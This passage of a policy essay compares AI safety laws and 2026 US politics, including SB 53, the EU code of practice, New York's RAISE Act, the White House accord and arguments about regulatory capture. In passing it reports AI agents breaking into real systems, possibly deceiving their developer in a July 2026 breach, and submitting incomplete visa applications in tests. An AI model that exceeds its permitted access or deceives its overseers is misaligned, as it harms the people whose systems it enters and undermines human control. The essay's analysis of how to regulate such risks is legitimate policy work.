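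The institute also kept working on loss of control, launching a £15 million international fund for alignment research in July 2025. Of the three dangers, only present harms lost their place in its work. The government removed bias from the institute's agenda while emphasising crime and national security, not the takeover stories that critics often blame for displacing it.

### Three legal texts

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers both rogue machines and human misuse. So do the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and New York's RAISE Act. This suggests that legislators don't have to choose between the two dangers.

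| Text | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| Code of practice, European Union | "lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" who want such weapons | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
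| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed | "the creation or use" of such weapons | A model that "acts with no meaningful human intervention" and does what would be a crime if a person did it |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Besides the two clauses in the table, a third covers a model that carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The clause depends on the absence of supervision rather than on whose goal the agent was pursuing, so it could apply to an agent that exceeds its orders or to one that a criminal has set loose. Applying it therefore doesn't require deciding whether to blame the machine.

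Most of the law's duties address both rogue machines and human misuse. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. But a developer does not have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, so someone who takes the takeover story seriously might reasonably find the law weak.

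The European code lists four systemic risks. Two appear in the table, and the others are large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of many people or important decision-makers. Before releasing a model, companies that sign must assess all four and explain why any remaining risk is acceptable. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This comes close to requiring a safety case, although signing is voluntary and a company can comply with the AI Act in other ways.

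The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Its list of reportable incidents included both "malicious use" of a model's weights and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law much closer to California's, but she kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

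The two state laws mostly don't cover present harms. A hiring program that rejects thousands of women, for example, isn't covered because it does not kill 50 people. But states can address such harms separately, as California has. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. New rules on discrimination by automated hiring systems had taken effect earlier the same month.

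SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident, so damage that builds up through many small decisions would never count, even if it ended in passive loss of control. The definitions fit recent events badly too. The July 2026 breach killed nobody, so whether SB 53 would have required a report depends largely on whether the agents had deceived their developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

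### What the failure of SB 1047 suggests

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Bareis and colleagues say SB 1047 had an alarmist existential-risk framing, and quote its reference to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But the bill's list of critical harms began with weapons of mass destruction, followed by cyberattacks on infrastructure, and mentioned models acting with little human oversight only after these.

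State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, which makes the comparison useful. He stated the danger of loss of control more plainly in the second, whereas we would expect him to have removed it if fear of an alarmist story had defeated the first. He also dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, along with compulsory audits and the attorney general's power to sue over catastrophic harm. The second bill required much less of companies, and this probably mattered more to its success than its account of the danger. A year had also passed, during which Newsom received advice from a panel of experts.

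### From "hoax" to accord

The Trump administration first acted on powerful models because of hacking. In June 2026 the president signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the order as setting up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently in response to cybersecurity risks. Anthropic had already restricted its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, Fortune (2026) reports. Officials could picture a criminal with a powerful hacking tool, so they could want the models checked without believing in an AI takeover.

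On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, developers to agree on the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Two days later Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*. In posts quoted by Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*, he compared the idea to warnings about climate change and described robots marching into cities.

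The history of frightening films was useful to people who dismissed warnings about AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said "we've all seen this movie before", meaning that the media invent a catastrophe and people panic. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* criticizes Trump for describing science-fiction scenes and ignoring the use of AI in war and surveillance. Films supply many of the least plausible warnings, and a politician who wants to avoid regulation can reply to those without refuting the careful ones.

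Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and intelligent president. That may satisfy someone who fears careless companies and trusts the president, but it doesn't address the fear that a head of state, of any party, might use AI to keep power.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of control:

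- They will monitor models during training and use for biological, chemical and cyber threats, and make sure that models do not hack or get into systems unexpectedly.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and fix any problems.
- Outside auditors will assess it independently.
- An independent committee of each company's board will review the audits and see that the company acts on them.

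The accord has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding". On the same day, he ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the change the start of a new era. The president adopted the term as praise for an industry, although researchers use it for the machine they fear might escape human control.

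The timing of the warnings supports the view that they forced Trump to change course, but share prices had also fallen, the midterm elections were approaching, and AI agents had broken into real systems that summer. The contents of the accord suggest that those break-ins mattered. It names models that get into other people's systems but doesn't limit training or mention extinction. The accord's outside auditors resemble Amodei's evaluators a little, but large companies also have outside auditors for their accounts.

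### The task force and the new Congress

On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to report. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult religious organisations and consumers as well as AI companies. At its first meeting it commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Trump calls AI takeover a hoax, yet his government is studying how to control models. Officials can evidently address part of a danger without accepting the public story about it.

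The report is also due to cover civil liberties and the effects of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Democrats replied that a task force could not replace enforceable rules.

In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton says of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The article also reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. This was far from a catastrophe, but requiring reports of minor failures may give early warning of serious ones.

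On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to have held their first board reviews. Outsiders will then be able to check whether the companies have done what they promised, but may not be able to tell whether the measures worked, because the published terms don't require the companies to release the audits.

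Meanwhile the Democrats had won both houses of Congress. More than half of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters passed over 40 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the poll asked about AI and data centres together, we can't tell how many voters were thinking of rogue machines. Many may have been thinking of their electricity bills, which neither framing mentions.

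The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. All of these could help against both rogue machines and human misuse. Some members of Congress also want companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence, which makes sense mainly as a way to prevent an AI takeover. Public support for more control over AI may help these bills, but there is no agreement yet on what a final law should include.

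The closest thing to a general framework is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. Lori Trahan, the Democrat, has been rewriting it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. That provision comes from the concerns of people who fear AI takeover, but the bill also covers ordinary incident reporting. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

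Any bill also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Even if they all voted together, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override a veto. It might be easier to win those votes for a bill about hacking or weapons than for one that requires Republicans to vote against the president's view of the "hoax".

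States could also divide the work with Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the December panel that states should keep control of deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His plan fits the problem reasonably well, because a state can prosecute fraud but cannot negotiate a treaty. It would work less well if Congress passed no legislation.

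### The charge of regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit. David Sacks applied this idea to AI when he accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Several critics made this charge in September 2026. Vance found it strange that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and called their request "a bit of a Trojan horse". Townhall accused Musk of seeking "anticompetitive regulatory capture". R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026) argued that California's new chatbot laws would protect big companies from start-ups. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned against letting companies use safety concerns to build a "moat". His agency was investigating several of the same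 companies over their conduct at the time.

Some history supports the charge. In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most powerful models. Licensing is the form of regulation most open to capture, because officials decide who may compete and often depend on existing companies for expertise. The House of Lords committee, which gave little weight to warnings of extinction, also asked the British government to guard against capture.

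Trump himself made the opposite complaint when he asked why AI firms wanted regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule cannot both ruin the leading companies and entrench them, so anyone making either charge needs to say which rule they mean.

Many of the proposed rules exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same threshold and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither would place much burden on a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model for dentists. A computing threshold will exempt fewer companies as computing gets cheaper, so legislators need to update it or combine it with a revenue test, as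 California did.

The industry's lobbying doesn't look like a united campaign for strict rules either. Schruers' trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law. The group has consistently argued for one national standard, and it estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions about productivity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed Trump's June order, which was voluntary.

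Advocacy groups, as well as companies, are asking for regulation. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says big technology companies cannot regulate themselves and wants pre-release reviews with "real teeth". Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future says people should not trust the companies' executives but should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. She wants strict rules that cover harm already done as well as future harm. People can accept her position whether they worry more about rogue agents or about governments that use AI to kill.

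Companies can also benefit when rules are weak or divided. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that a lack of international agreement would make capture easier for authoritarian states and bad corporate actors. They add that cultures may disagree about which AI scenario is worst, so rules written only in rich countries may leave out the dangers that others care about most. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. No start-up loses by this, but it gives the regulated company too much say in its own supervision, which is the main worry about capture.

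A better way to judge a proposal is by what it would require of its supporters. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A company could have supported that bill out of sincere concern about catastrophe and still gained protection from stricter state laws. Trahan's revised outline would let those laws stand, so companies that still support it will be accepting a rule that binds them without that protection.
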